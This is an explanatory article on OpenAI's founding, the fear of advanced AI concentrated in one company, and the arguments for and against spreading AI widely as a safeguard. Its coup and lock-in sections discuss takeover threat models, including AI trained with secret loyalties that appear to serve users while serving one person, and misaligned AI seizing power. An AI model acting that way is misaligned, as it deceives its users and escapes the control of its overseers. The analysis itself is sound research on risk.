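# Concentration of advanced AI in a few companies, and the non-profit laboratories founded to prevent it

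## The fear behind OpenAI's founding in 2015

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. They started it partly because they feared that a single company, most likely Google, would be the first to build AI as capable as a person and would then have that AI to itself. OpenAI has since become a very large company itself, worth $852 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

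The founders called the machine they worried about human-level AI, strong AI or superhuman machine intelligence, terms with slightly different meanings. The usual term now is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some writers prefer transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, because many arguments depend on the size of the effect and not on whether a machine matches a person at every task. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models.

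### A small field with a few rich buyers

In 2014 the most promising AI method was deep learning, in which a program made of many layers of simple units learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by people. Yoshua Bengio, a researcher at the University of Montreal, estimated in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that about 50 people worldwide could do it well, many of them still graduate students.

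Companies had already started bidding for AI researchers. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reconstructed one auction in *Ego, fear and money*, in which Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students sold their services after their striking 2012 result in image recognition. The Chinese firm Baidu had first offered $12 million. Microsoft dropped out twice, and Hinton stopped the auction while bids were still rising, with Google winning at $44 million.

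One of the early bidders was DeepMind, a London start-up that Demis Hassabis and two colleagues had set up in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis had always told employees that DeepMind would stay independent because that was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous, but the auction changed his mind. Google and Facebook both wanted the company, and the founders' conditions were no military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google in January 2014. MIT Technology Review put the price at more than $400 million at the time, Fortune (2023) at $500 million, and Metz and colleagues at $650 million.

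Google then had more leading AI researchers than any other company, but it didn't have a monopoly. Bengio informally estimated that DeepMind employed about a dozen of the 50 experts, so buying it gave Google roughly a quarter of the world's specialists, in addition to Hinton and his students. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, had estimated shortly before that the company employed between 5 and 50 percent of the leading experts in machine learning, a range too wide to be of much use. Facebook had meanwhile hired Yann LeCun, another originator of deep learning, and Amazon and Microsoft were also recruiting.

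Google's lead in compute is harder to measure for 2015. Norvig said that the company had attracted Hinton by offering to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. The best numbers come from a July 2017 email, published by OpenAI (2024), in which Sutskever guessed that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000 graphics chips (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in deep learning) and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. Sutskever also wrote that summer that big clusters had only recently become able to speed up a single large experiment, so an academic laboratory had once been able to compete with Google. In early 2016 he still considered clusters less important than the ideas of top people. This probably explains why a non-profit looked like a serious answer to Google, since a good cause and decent pay might attract enough researchers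 if only a few dozen were needed.

The worry about power predated OpenAI. MIT Technology Review ended its 2014 article by asking what the first company with a true AI would do with it. Bengio answered that there was no need to worry, because industry's work was still far from that point. Nearly two years later, OpenAI listed him as an adviser.

### What the founders wrote

Most of the founders' correspondence is public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the non-profit purpose. The emails came out gradually as each side argued its case. The court never decided whose account of the founding is right, because a jury found in May 2026 that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

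Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, raised the idea with Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. In the email, which the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reproduced in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It would recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field and pay them what a successful start-up pays, and the technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

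Altman gave no reason why Google shouldn't be first. He seems to have assumed that Musk needed none.

A month later Altman gave more detail of the plan in an email, which is among the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman called this the distributed version of the future and thought it the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it, and neither man mentioned the tension between a distributed future and a committee of five.

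In November Musk suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". On 8 December he and Altman drafted the opening of the press release. Musk's version promised to spread AI technology as broadly as possible, so that "the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated" and develops towards the future that humanity as a whole wants. An hour later Altman sent back a plainer text, which said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

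The public announcement appeared three days later, without the word "concentrated". OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and did not mention Google. That wording is on the company's site now, but it differs from a copy posted the same day by Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. The copy ends the phrase with "as is possible safely". Both versions state the hope for widely distributed AI without mentioning the fear that had prompted it.

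In the announcement, OpenAI also promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. It said its backers had committed $1 billion. Musk had pushed for that figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He had offered to cover whatever the others didn't, and eventually gave about $38 million.

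Musk stated the fear openly a few months later. In April 2016 a New York Times columnist wanted his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who had called Musk's worries about AI hysterical. Musk replied to his chief of staff on 27 April that powerful technologies are double-edged, that it was wise to ensure that AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that "that is why we created OpenAI." His private emails express the same fear, which suggests that this was not just a motive polished for the public. In February he had told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be really bad news if a laboratory with a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

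Altman still appealed to the same idea in 2023, when he told Musk in a text message that OpenAI had kept Google and everyone else off the path to "unilateral control over AGI" (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026).

### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk distrusted Google largely because he distrusted its co-founder, Larry Page, who had been his friend for years. According to Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, he warned Page that AI might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page replied that this would merely be the next stage of evolution, and called him a "specist" for favouring humans over intelligent machines. *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, in The Indian Express, reports that Musk testified at the trial that Page would have been fine with AI wiping out all humans so long as the AI survived, and that OpenAI exists because of the insult. He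 said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on an open-source non-profit. None of these accounts includes Page's own version.

The accounts also disagree about the date. Musk's complaint dates the exchange to 2013, as does Fortune, which drew on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk and placed the fight at a birthday party that year. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, described a party in the Napa Valley in July 2015, where people gathered round a fire pit to listen. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that Musk's testimony put the meeting in 2015, which contradicts his own complaint. Perhaps the two men had this argument more than once.

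The date of the quarrel affects what it can explain. If it happened in 2013, it helps to explain why Musk and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind before Google could, and why Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. If it happened in July 2015, it cannot have been the origin of OpenAI, because Altman had proposed the laboratory in May and Musk had agreed to the plan in June. Musk testified that he came up with the idea himself, but the emails suggest that it was Altman's. The quarrel seems more likely to explain why Musk put his money and energy into it.

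### Two fears in one

The founders were afraid of two different things and rarely pulled them apart.

OpenAI's founders feared that AI would escape human control through misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Altman had this in mind in 2015 when he wrote, in a passage quoted in Musk's complaint, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The founders also feared that AI would stay under control and that the people controlling it would use it to rule everyone else, which is the point of Musk's remark about the ring. The announcement referred to both fears when it mentioned how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly".

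Musk's quarrel with Page also combined a worry about runaway machines with a claim about owners. Page's indifference to human extinction alarmed Musk, who concluded that Page shouldn't be in charge. The link is reasonable, since a careless owner is more likely to build something that gets out of control.

The fear of runaway AI and the fear of monopoly are only partly linked, and a remedy for one danger can make the other worse. If misalignment were completely solved, a company's AI would not run away, but its owner would be more dangerous because the AI would carry out any order. If a hundred laboratories had equally strong AI and none knew how to make it safe, no owner could dominate the rest, but an accident could start at any of them. The founders partly saw this. In the 2015 announcement, they included the word "safely", a concession to the fear of runaway AI, in a sentence about the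 fear of monopoly. Within a month, Sutskever wrote that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

The founders' fear about who would own advanced AI extended from Google to Musk in 2017, when he wanted control of a planned for-profit company. Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

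### Five things that can be concentrated or spread

The phrase "broadly and evenly distributed" does not specify what everyone is supposed to get. At least five things can be concentrated among a few or shared by many, and one can become more concentrated without the others doing so.

1. The knowledge of how to build a model. OpenAI developed its language models from the transformer, a design that Google had invented, so Google's lead in ideas did not keep a rival from using them.
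2. The model itself, which is the set of numerical parameters that training produces. If anyone can download and run those parameters, it is an open-weight model. In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper on its model GPT-3 but licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, so outsiders got much of the knowledge without the model.
3. Access to its use. By late 2023 about 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and none of them needed to possess the model or know how to build one.
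4. Decisions about it, such as what to train, what to release and what to forbid. Altman's five-person committee would have held these, and in October 2015 he also proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous.
5. The income from it. A company could give all its profits to the public and still keep the model, the know-how and every decision to itself.

The founders moved from one of these to another without saying so. In their drafts, they wrote about spreading AI technology, but the concrete promises in the announcement, about papers, code and patents, mostly concerned knowledge. The founding certificate also comes in two wordings. Musk's complaint quotes a commitment to "open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but the trial exhibit described by The Verge has "distribute" instead of "open source", probably because it is a later revision.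 The announcement had described spreading AI, but by the time OpenAI had a staff of 60, it described its mission as spreading AGI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible. A laboratory could keep that promise while a handful of people ran the only AGI in the world.

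## How control of advanced AI could become power over everyone else

Neither Altman nor Musk explained how Google, a company that sells advertising and software, would come to rule anybody. The missing argument has five steps:

1. One developer gets ahead of the others.
2. It puts its AI to work on AI research, and the lead grows.
3. AI takes over the jobs of the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
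4. The developer, or whoever controls it, turns the lead into military, political or economic control.
5. That control lasts.

Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that in catastrophe arguments generally, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. Evidence that AI can cause severe disruption does not establish that anyone could use it to rule the world, or keep ruling.

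### Bostrom's decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Musk and Altman both publicly recommended before they founded OpenAI. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making power at the top can prevent challenges to itself. "Singleton" is a neutral term that covers a democratic world government, a global dictatorship or a single dominant machine. Bostrom worried most about a dominant machine, but much of his reasoning about leads also applies to the owner of an obedient AI.

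Bostrom thought that whether one project would get far ahead of all the others depended largely on two lengths of time. One is how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition he called the takeoff. The other is how far the second-best project lags behind the best. If the takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side. A takeoff of months or years could lead to either result.

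The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom thought it might have been able to, by force or by negotiating a world government from a position of strength. But it had few bombs at first, and many people would have had to agree to use them for conquest. A four-year monopoly on the bomb was not enough by itself, so there is reason to be cautious about what a company could do with a lead of several months.

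### What a lead of some months is worth

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months and the leading developer is *L* months ahead of a rival. The rival needs *L/d* more doublings to reach the leader's current level, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L/d*).

The best-known estimate of how quickly AI capabilities double comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its first estimate, in March 2025, was that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November.

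| Lead in months | Factor if capability doubles every 7 months | Factor if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 | 11 | 102 |

A developer with a year's lead now has models that can handle tasks about ten times as long as its rival's models can, up from about three times at the older pace of progress. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours. The models of a developer a year behind would be limited to tasks of about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

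If both developers keep doubling every 3.6 months, the factor of ten between them stays the same, and the rival reaches each milestone a year after the leader. During that year, the leader can do something that nobody else can. The leader will have better AI by the time the rival catches up to that milestone, but this may not matter if the rival only needs AI that is good enough, for instance to protect its own computers.

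Now suppose instead that the leader's AI does so much of the research that the leader doubles its capability every 2.4 months (a made-up figure for illustration), while the rival still takes 3.6. The leader gets five doublings a year and the rival three and a third, so the tenfold advantage grows to 32-fold after one year and about 100-fold after two. The time the rival would need to reach the leader's current level at its own pace grows from 12 months to 18 after one year and 24 after two.

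A lead can also become more valuable even if the head start stays the same length. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper about what happens if AI greatly speeds up research, illustrates this with two economies that follow the same growth curve, e^(t²), with one starting one unit of time earlier. This curve steepens faster than ordinary exponential growth, so the ratio between the two economies keeps rising, as e^(2t+1). The early starter is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2, because it always reaches the steeper part of the curve first.

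Whether real leads will widen like this depends on who gets the speed-up. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had not released the AI systems behind this speed-up. If developers keep their best research tools to themselves, the leader speeds up first and the gap grows. If rivals can buy tools that are just as good, everyone speeds up together, so the leader stays ahead by the same factor but rivals trail by fewer months.

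Followers also have an easier job than leaders. They know which approaches worked, can hire the people who made them work, and can sometimes copy the result, as OpenAI did when it built on Google's transformer. A leader could plausibly extend its lead, but this is far from automatic and depends heavily on keeping its methods secret.

### Task length is not power

Having AI that can complete tasks ten times as long doesn't give anyone ten times as much money or ten times as many tanks, partly because of the kind of tasks being measured. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained and well specified so that people and AI systems can be compared fairly, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. A two-hour task in METR's sense is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Running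 a ministry and persuading a general to change sides are not tasks of this kind.

Figures from inside the companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October the company's agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used such data to argue that benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the discrepancy is growing. He has a point about the current level of ability, but performance on real research tasks is also improving fast. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23 percent in March.

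Reliability matters too. A time horizon describes tasks that a model gets right half the time. If a plan needs ten such tasks in a row to succeed, with no second chances, it works about once in a thousand attempts. This is a bigger problem for people attempting a coup than for programmers, who can usually try again.

Power also depends on how many copies of a model the developer can run, what those copies can reach, and whether anyone follows their instructions, none of which is measured by tests of the model. A rival with an older model and ten times as many chips might get more done. A lead would be decisive if it crossed some threshold, such as letting the developer find flaws in an opponent's software faster than the opponent can repair them. The formula doesn't show where such thresholds lie, and they might be as low as a factor of two in one contest and above a factor of a hundred in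 another.

### Ruling without other people

The argument depends mostly on AI replacing the people whose help a company would need to take over. Google had no army in 2015, and no AI company has one now. The usual objection is that a takeover would require the help of thousands of people, who would refuse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2005), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues. Even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters, who run the state and put down revolts and who can desert a leader they dislike. The need to keep these supporters content limits what a ruler can do long before anyone deserts. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike.

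If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials and obeyed only the ruler, the ruler could suppress a revolt without relying on people who might refuse orders or need to be paid off. This is the main difference from the American nuclear monopoly, since a president in 1946 still needed generals, aircrews and Congress.

This has not happened yet, and there are reasons to think it would take a while. Software can spread to a million computers in a day, but robots have to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Armies and ministries would also have to hand over the work, and they can refuse or keep people in the most important positions. But a government may not keep soldiers in charge for long if it thinks doing so will lose it a war against a country that automates first.

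A small group that used AI to take power would also need the AI to be loyal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how such a coup could happen. In a discussion of this work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that the plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. If they wrongly trusted a misaligned AI, the coup would give it a very good opportunity to take power for itself. So for the plotters to end up in charge, the risk of AI escaping human control must already have been mostly dealt with, at least in their own systems.

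### Seizing a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research group in Oxford. They identify three risk factors for illegitimate seizures of power by one person or a small group, including seizures by an elected leader who removes the checks on their own office.

One person could gain this power through an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them. The head of a government, an army or a company could require the institution's AI systems to obey that person rather than the law or the institution's rules. Once these systems do enough of the work, nobody is left who could refuse an unlawful order.

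AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Someone at an AI developer might train a model to appear to serve its users while actually serving one person. The loyalty could then spread to later models, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and to a government that buys its AI from that company alone. Because every copy of the model would share the loyalty, the conspirator would have to corrupt one training process without anyone noticing, rather than recruit thousands of people without a leak.

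The remaining factor is exclusive access. If a few people can use AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or breaking into computers, they may be able to plan and act before anyone can respond. This risk depends on the size of their lead, whereas secret loyalties in AI supplied to the army would be dangerous even if ten companies were equally advanced.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore propose that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. They also propose that military AI follow the law rather than a single commander, and that several parties with reasons to watch one another have access to the most capable systems.

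The best objection to the idea that a company could use AI to seize power is that states control territory and armed force. A data centre stands in some country, draws electricity from that country's grid and employs people whom the local police can arrest. A government that felt threatened by a company could quickly seize its chips. A coup by a company alone against an alert and hostile government therefore seems the least likely scenario. It seems more likely that a government leader would use a company's AI against the rest of the state, or that a government would depend so much on one company's AI that it couldn't act against the company without disabling itself.

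Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ranked the actors who might seize power with AI in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and finally AI companies, which he admitted were awkward for him to include. AI companies control the data centres, the models and the expertise, and some of them talk to very large numbers of people every day, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He also said in 2026 that he was uncomfortable with how power was gathering in the industry "almost overnight". Amodei has an interest in seeming responsible, but his warning about AI companies is more credible because it includes Anthropic and goes against its interest.

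Taking over one state is still far from ruling the world, since other states have armies and some have nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a technological lead could remove that protection. A country with missile defences good enough to stop any retaliation could safely strike first. But its rivals would see this coming and might attack while they still could, so a lead large enough to threaten everyone could start a war before the leading country gained control.

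### Getting rich enough to dominate

Control of AI could also become power through the economy, without a coup and perhaps without breaking any law. As AI does more of the work, a smaller share of income goes to wages and a larger share to the owners of capital and land. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that ownership is already much more unequal than income, and that people with only their labour to sell would find it ever harder to catch up.

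If control of advanced AI let one group's economy grow faster than everyone else's, the gap between them would widen every year. The American economy grew about 3 percent a year between 1950 and 2020. At 1.5 percent, it would have ended up a little over a third of its actual size. With much faster growth, a gap that large could open in a few years.

A company or country with a brief lead could also use it to gain lasting advantages. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention scarce minerals, sites for power stations, patents filed on an unprecedented scale and regulations written to suit the leader. Their most extreme example is industry in space. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever first built factories beyond it could come to dwarf everyone else without attacking anyone or even making anyone poorer.

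Amodei's essay compares today's concentration of wealth with the Gilded Age. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American GDP, which would be roughly $600 billion today, and Elon Musk's was already larger than that at the start of 2026. Amodei worried more about the political effects than about the luxury. Democracy rests partly on the economy needing people to run it. If AI can run the economy without them, people lose leverage they have always taken for granted.

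The first obstacle on this route is that customers can switch to a competitor. A company whose model is ten times better by some measure can still charge only for the difference between its product and the next best one, and for many jobs last year's AI is good enough. When several developers have models of similar quality, competition passes most of the gains on to users.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that a customer that has adapted its data, security and staff to one supplier's products may face large costs when it switches to another. Several models that appear to compete may also run on the same cloud or the same make of chip. Marciniak writes that concentration alone does not establish a violation of anyone's rights. The risk is greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, can't easily replace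 the provider, can't see how it makes its decisions and have nowhere to appeal. These conditions are useful because people can check whether a company meets them. An AI company whose systems decide who gets a job or a loan might meet all four, unlike a dominant maker of video games, which meets none.

Customers' power to switch also wouldn't restrain a leader that didn't want customers. A developer with a large enough lead might earn more by keeping its best AI for itself and using it to trade, invent or compete with the firms that used to buy from it.

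Wealth is a legal claim, worth something only while a government enforces it. Governments can tax a company, break it up or nationalise it, and have done all of these to companies that looked too powerful to challenge. So wealth would give an AI company power over everyone else only if it also bought enough political influence to stop the government from acting. This has happened on a smaller scale in many places. Gaining that influence would be easier if the government depended on the company for tax revenue, defence and administration.

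### Making control last

Some people rank the danger of a few people using AI to gain power over everyone else next to extinction because it could lead to lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that becomes very hard to reverse. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks, meaning those from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

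Past tyrannies have ended because the tyrant died, supporters deserted, the people revolted or a foreign army invaded. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe technologies that could prevent most of these endings. A regime could save a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so loyalty would not fade from one generation to the next. AI surveillance could find dissenters before they organised. If one country became much stronger than all the others together, it would in effect be a world government, and no foreign army could defeat it.

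Some writers compare a stored AI with constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy them unchanged. But Christians and Muslims have kept their texts with great care and still split into many branches, because a fixed text has to be applied to situations its writers never imagined. A saved model would have the same problem. Its owners could update it, but then they would have to decide who controls the updates, and ruling groups quarrel about such decisions. An AI might be better than a book at working out what its founders would have wanted, but nobody knows, because nobody has ever run a government this way.

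Depending on AI is also far from being unable to stop using it. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to get it back. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a country that lets AI run its tax office can reverse that decision if it could still hire tax inspectors.

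The same technology could protect a good arrangement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries might agree to build a treaty into their automated armies so that neither could break it. This would make a promise to share power much more believable than it is today. A mistaken promise would also be much harder to correct, and they warn that such agreements could persist even after both sides regretted them.

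Lasting control has the least evidence of the five steps. The lead and the use of AI in research can both be measured. Armies and offices are starting to automate, and there are many past coups and monopolies to study. But there is no example of a permanent regime, so the case for permanence rests entirely on arguments about what future technology would allow.

### What 272 experts expected

Experts who know the arguments take the risk seriously but do not agree on how it would come about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 of them in late 2025 to compare 24 risks from AI. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise. They assigned probabilities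 to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030.

Power centralisation came fourth for severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means very little. The experts gave power centralisation an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 12 to 25 percent. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

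The 18 percent covers more than the chance of an AI-enabled coup. The category was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition included growing inequality, so an expert who expected nothing worse than a few very rich companies could rate it highly. The threshold for catastrophe was also fairly low. It could be met by more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

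The experts also rated a second scenario, in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from about 17 percent to 7 for competition between developers, but only from 18 to 11 for power centralisation. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits.

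## Spreading AI capability widely as a safeguard

If the danger is that only one group has very capable AI, the obvious remedy is to give it to everybody. This was the first answer OpenAI's founders had to Google. In June 2015, Altman called a future with widely distributed AI the safest one, and OpenAI's promise to publish its papers and code was meant to help bring it about.

### Many agents keeping one another in check

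When OpenAI launched, the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and can act together to restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

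Brockman made the argument more briefly in March 2016, in draft answers to a Wired fact checker that he showed to Musk. If there were many agents with about the same capabilities, he wrote, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Musk replied that it sounded good.

The argument is attractive because it addresses both monopolists and criminals. A company can't dominate people whose AI is as good as its own, and a criminal with an AI faces far more law-abiding people who also have AIs. But the argument holds only under certain conditions.

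For this safeguard to work, the agents need similar capability. Sharing a program doesn't guarantee that, because running it also takes chips. Sutskever guessed in 2017 that Google Brain had more than 150 times as many graphics chips as OpenAI. At that ratio, Google could have run more than 150 copies of a shared program for each copy OpenAI ran. Publishing also gave OpenAI's findings to Google, the company OpenAI was meant to counter.

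For spreading AI capability to work as a safeguard, defence also has to keep pace with attack. Suppose that each owner of a powerful AI has a 0.1 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of releasing something catastrophic that nobody can stop. The yearly risk is about 1 percent with 10 owners and 63 percent with 1,000. The well-behaved owners reduce this risk only if their AIs can catch the attacker or block the attack.

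Finally, this safeguard depends on nobody jumping far ahead. Many AIs can restrain a bad actor whose AI is roughly as good as theirs, but they may be useless against one whose AI has suddenly become a hundred times better.

### Scott Alexander's objection

Six days after OpenAI's announcement, Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, attacked the idea of sharing AI openly in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because he skips the tests. The hope had always been that the smartest researchers would join Dr. Good and give him enough of a lead to do the testing. Alexander argued that openness risks letting the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI develops, because Dr. Amoral could download Dr. Good's published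 work and switch it on while Dr. Good was still testing.

Alexander thought this risk was serious for two reasons, one of which was that AI might improve very abruptly. Evolution took 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but humans took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. If AI progress is similar, there may be very little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody can keep up with, so it would hardly matter who had been given a copy.

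Alexander's other reason was that nobody knew how to control a superhuman AI. He complained that Musk and Altman kept discussing who would "use" one "as if it were a microwave or something". He said he would be overjoyed to learn that Dr. Evil was using the first superintelligence, because it would mean that somebody had it under control.

He also doubted that a monopoly would be so terrible. If AI develops slowly, a government will notice a company becoming a quarter as powerful as the government is, and will regulate the company or break it up. If progress is so fast that AI can outgrow the American military before anyone notices, it would be foolish to give everyone the research, including people who would misuse it.

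This dilemma leaves out the possibility that a government comes to depend on the company, or that a leader uses the company's AI against the rest of the state. Neither requires AI to become more powerful than the army overnight. Alexander was also relaxed about the worst case, writing that if Google took over the world, Larry Page might be no worse a ruler than the existing ones. That is much less reassuring if nobody could ever remove Page or his successors.

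Alexander is more convincing about misalignment, because the many-agents argument assumes that each AI does what its owner wants. If it doesn't, having more owners only increases the chance of an accident.

A few months later, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing resources, and he wanted public opinion to turn against big secret projects. He has been right about the computing so far, which makes it harder for a lone amateur to become Dr. Amoral. AI has also improved through fairly steady doublings rather than one enormous jump. But a careless company or government with plenty of chips could still become Dr. Amoral, and it would benefit from published research more than almost anyone.

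### Sharing the fruits but not the science

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court exhibits sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. The sender warned that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

Sutskever mostly conceded the point. He wrote that if AI took off suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. It would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for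 the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

The founders had never planned to release everything. In November 2015 Altman had proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Still, Sutskever's email changed the proposed safeguard. If OpenAI keeps the science to itself, other people don't have comparable AIs to keep a bad actor in check, and that bad actor could be OpenAI. They also have to trust OpenAI to share the benefits. Neither man mentioned this. In his answers for Wired eleven weeks later, Brockman said that OpenAI might not always give its research away, and also that many equal agents would restrain a bad one.

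### Good for now, dangerous later

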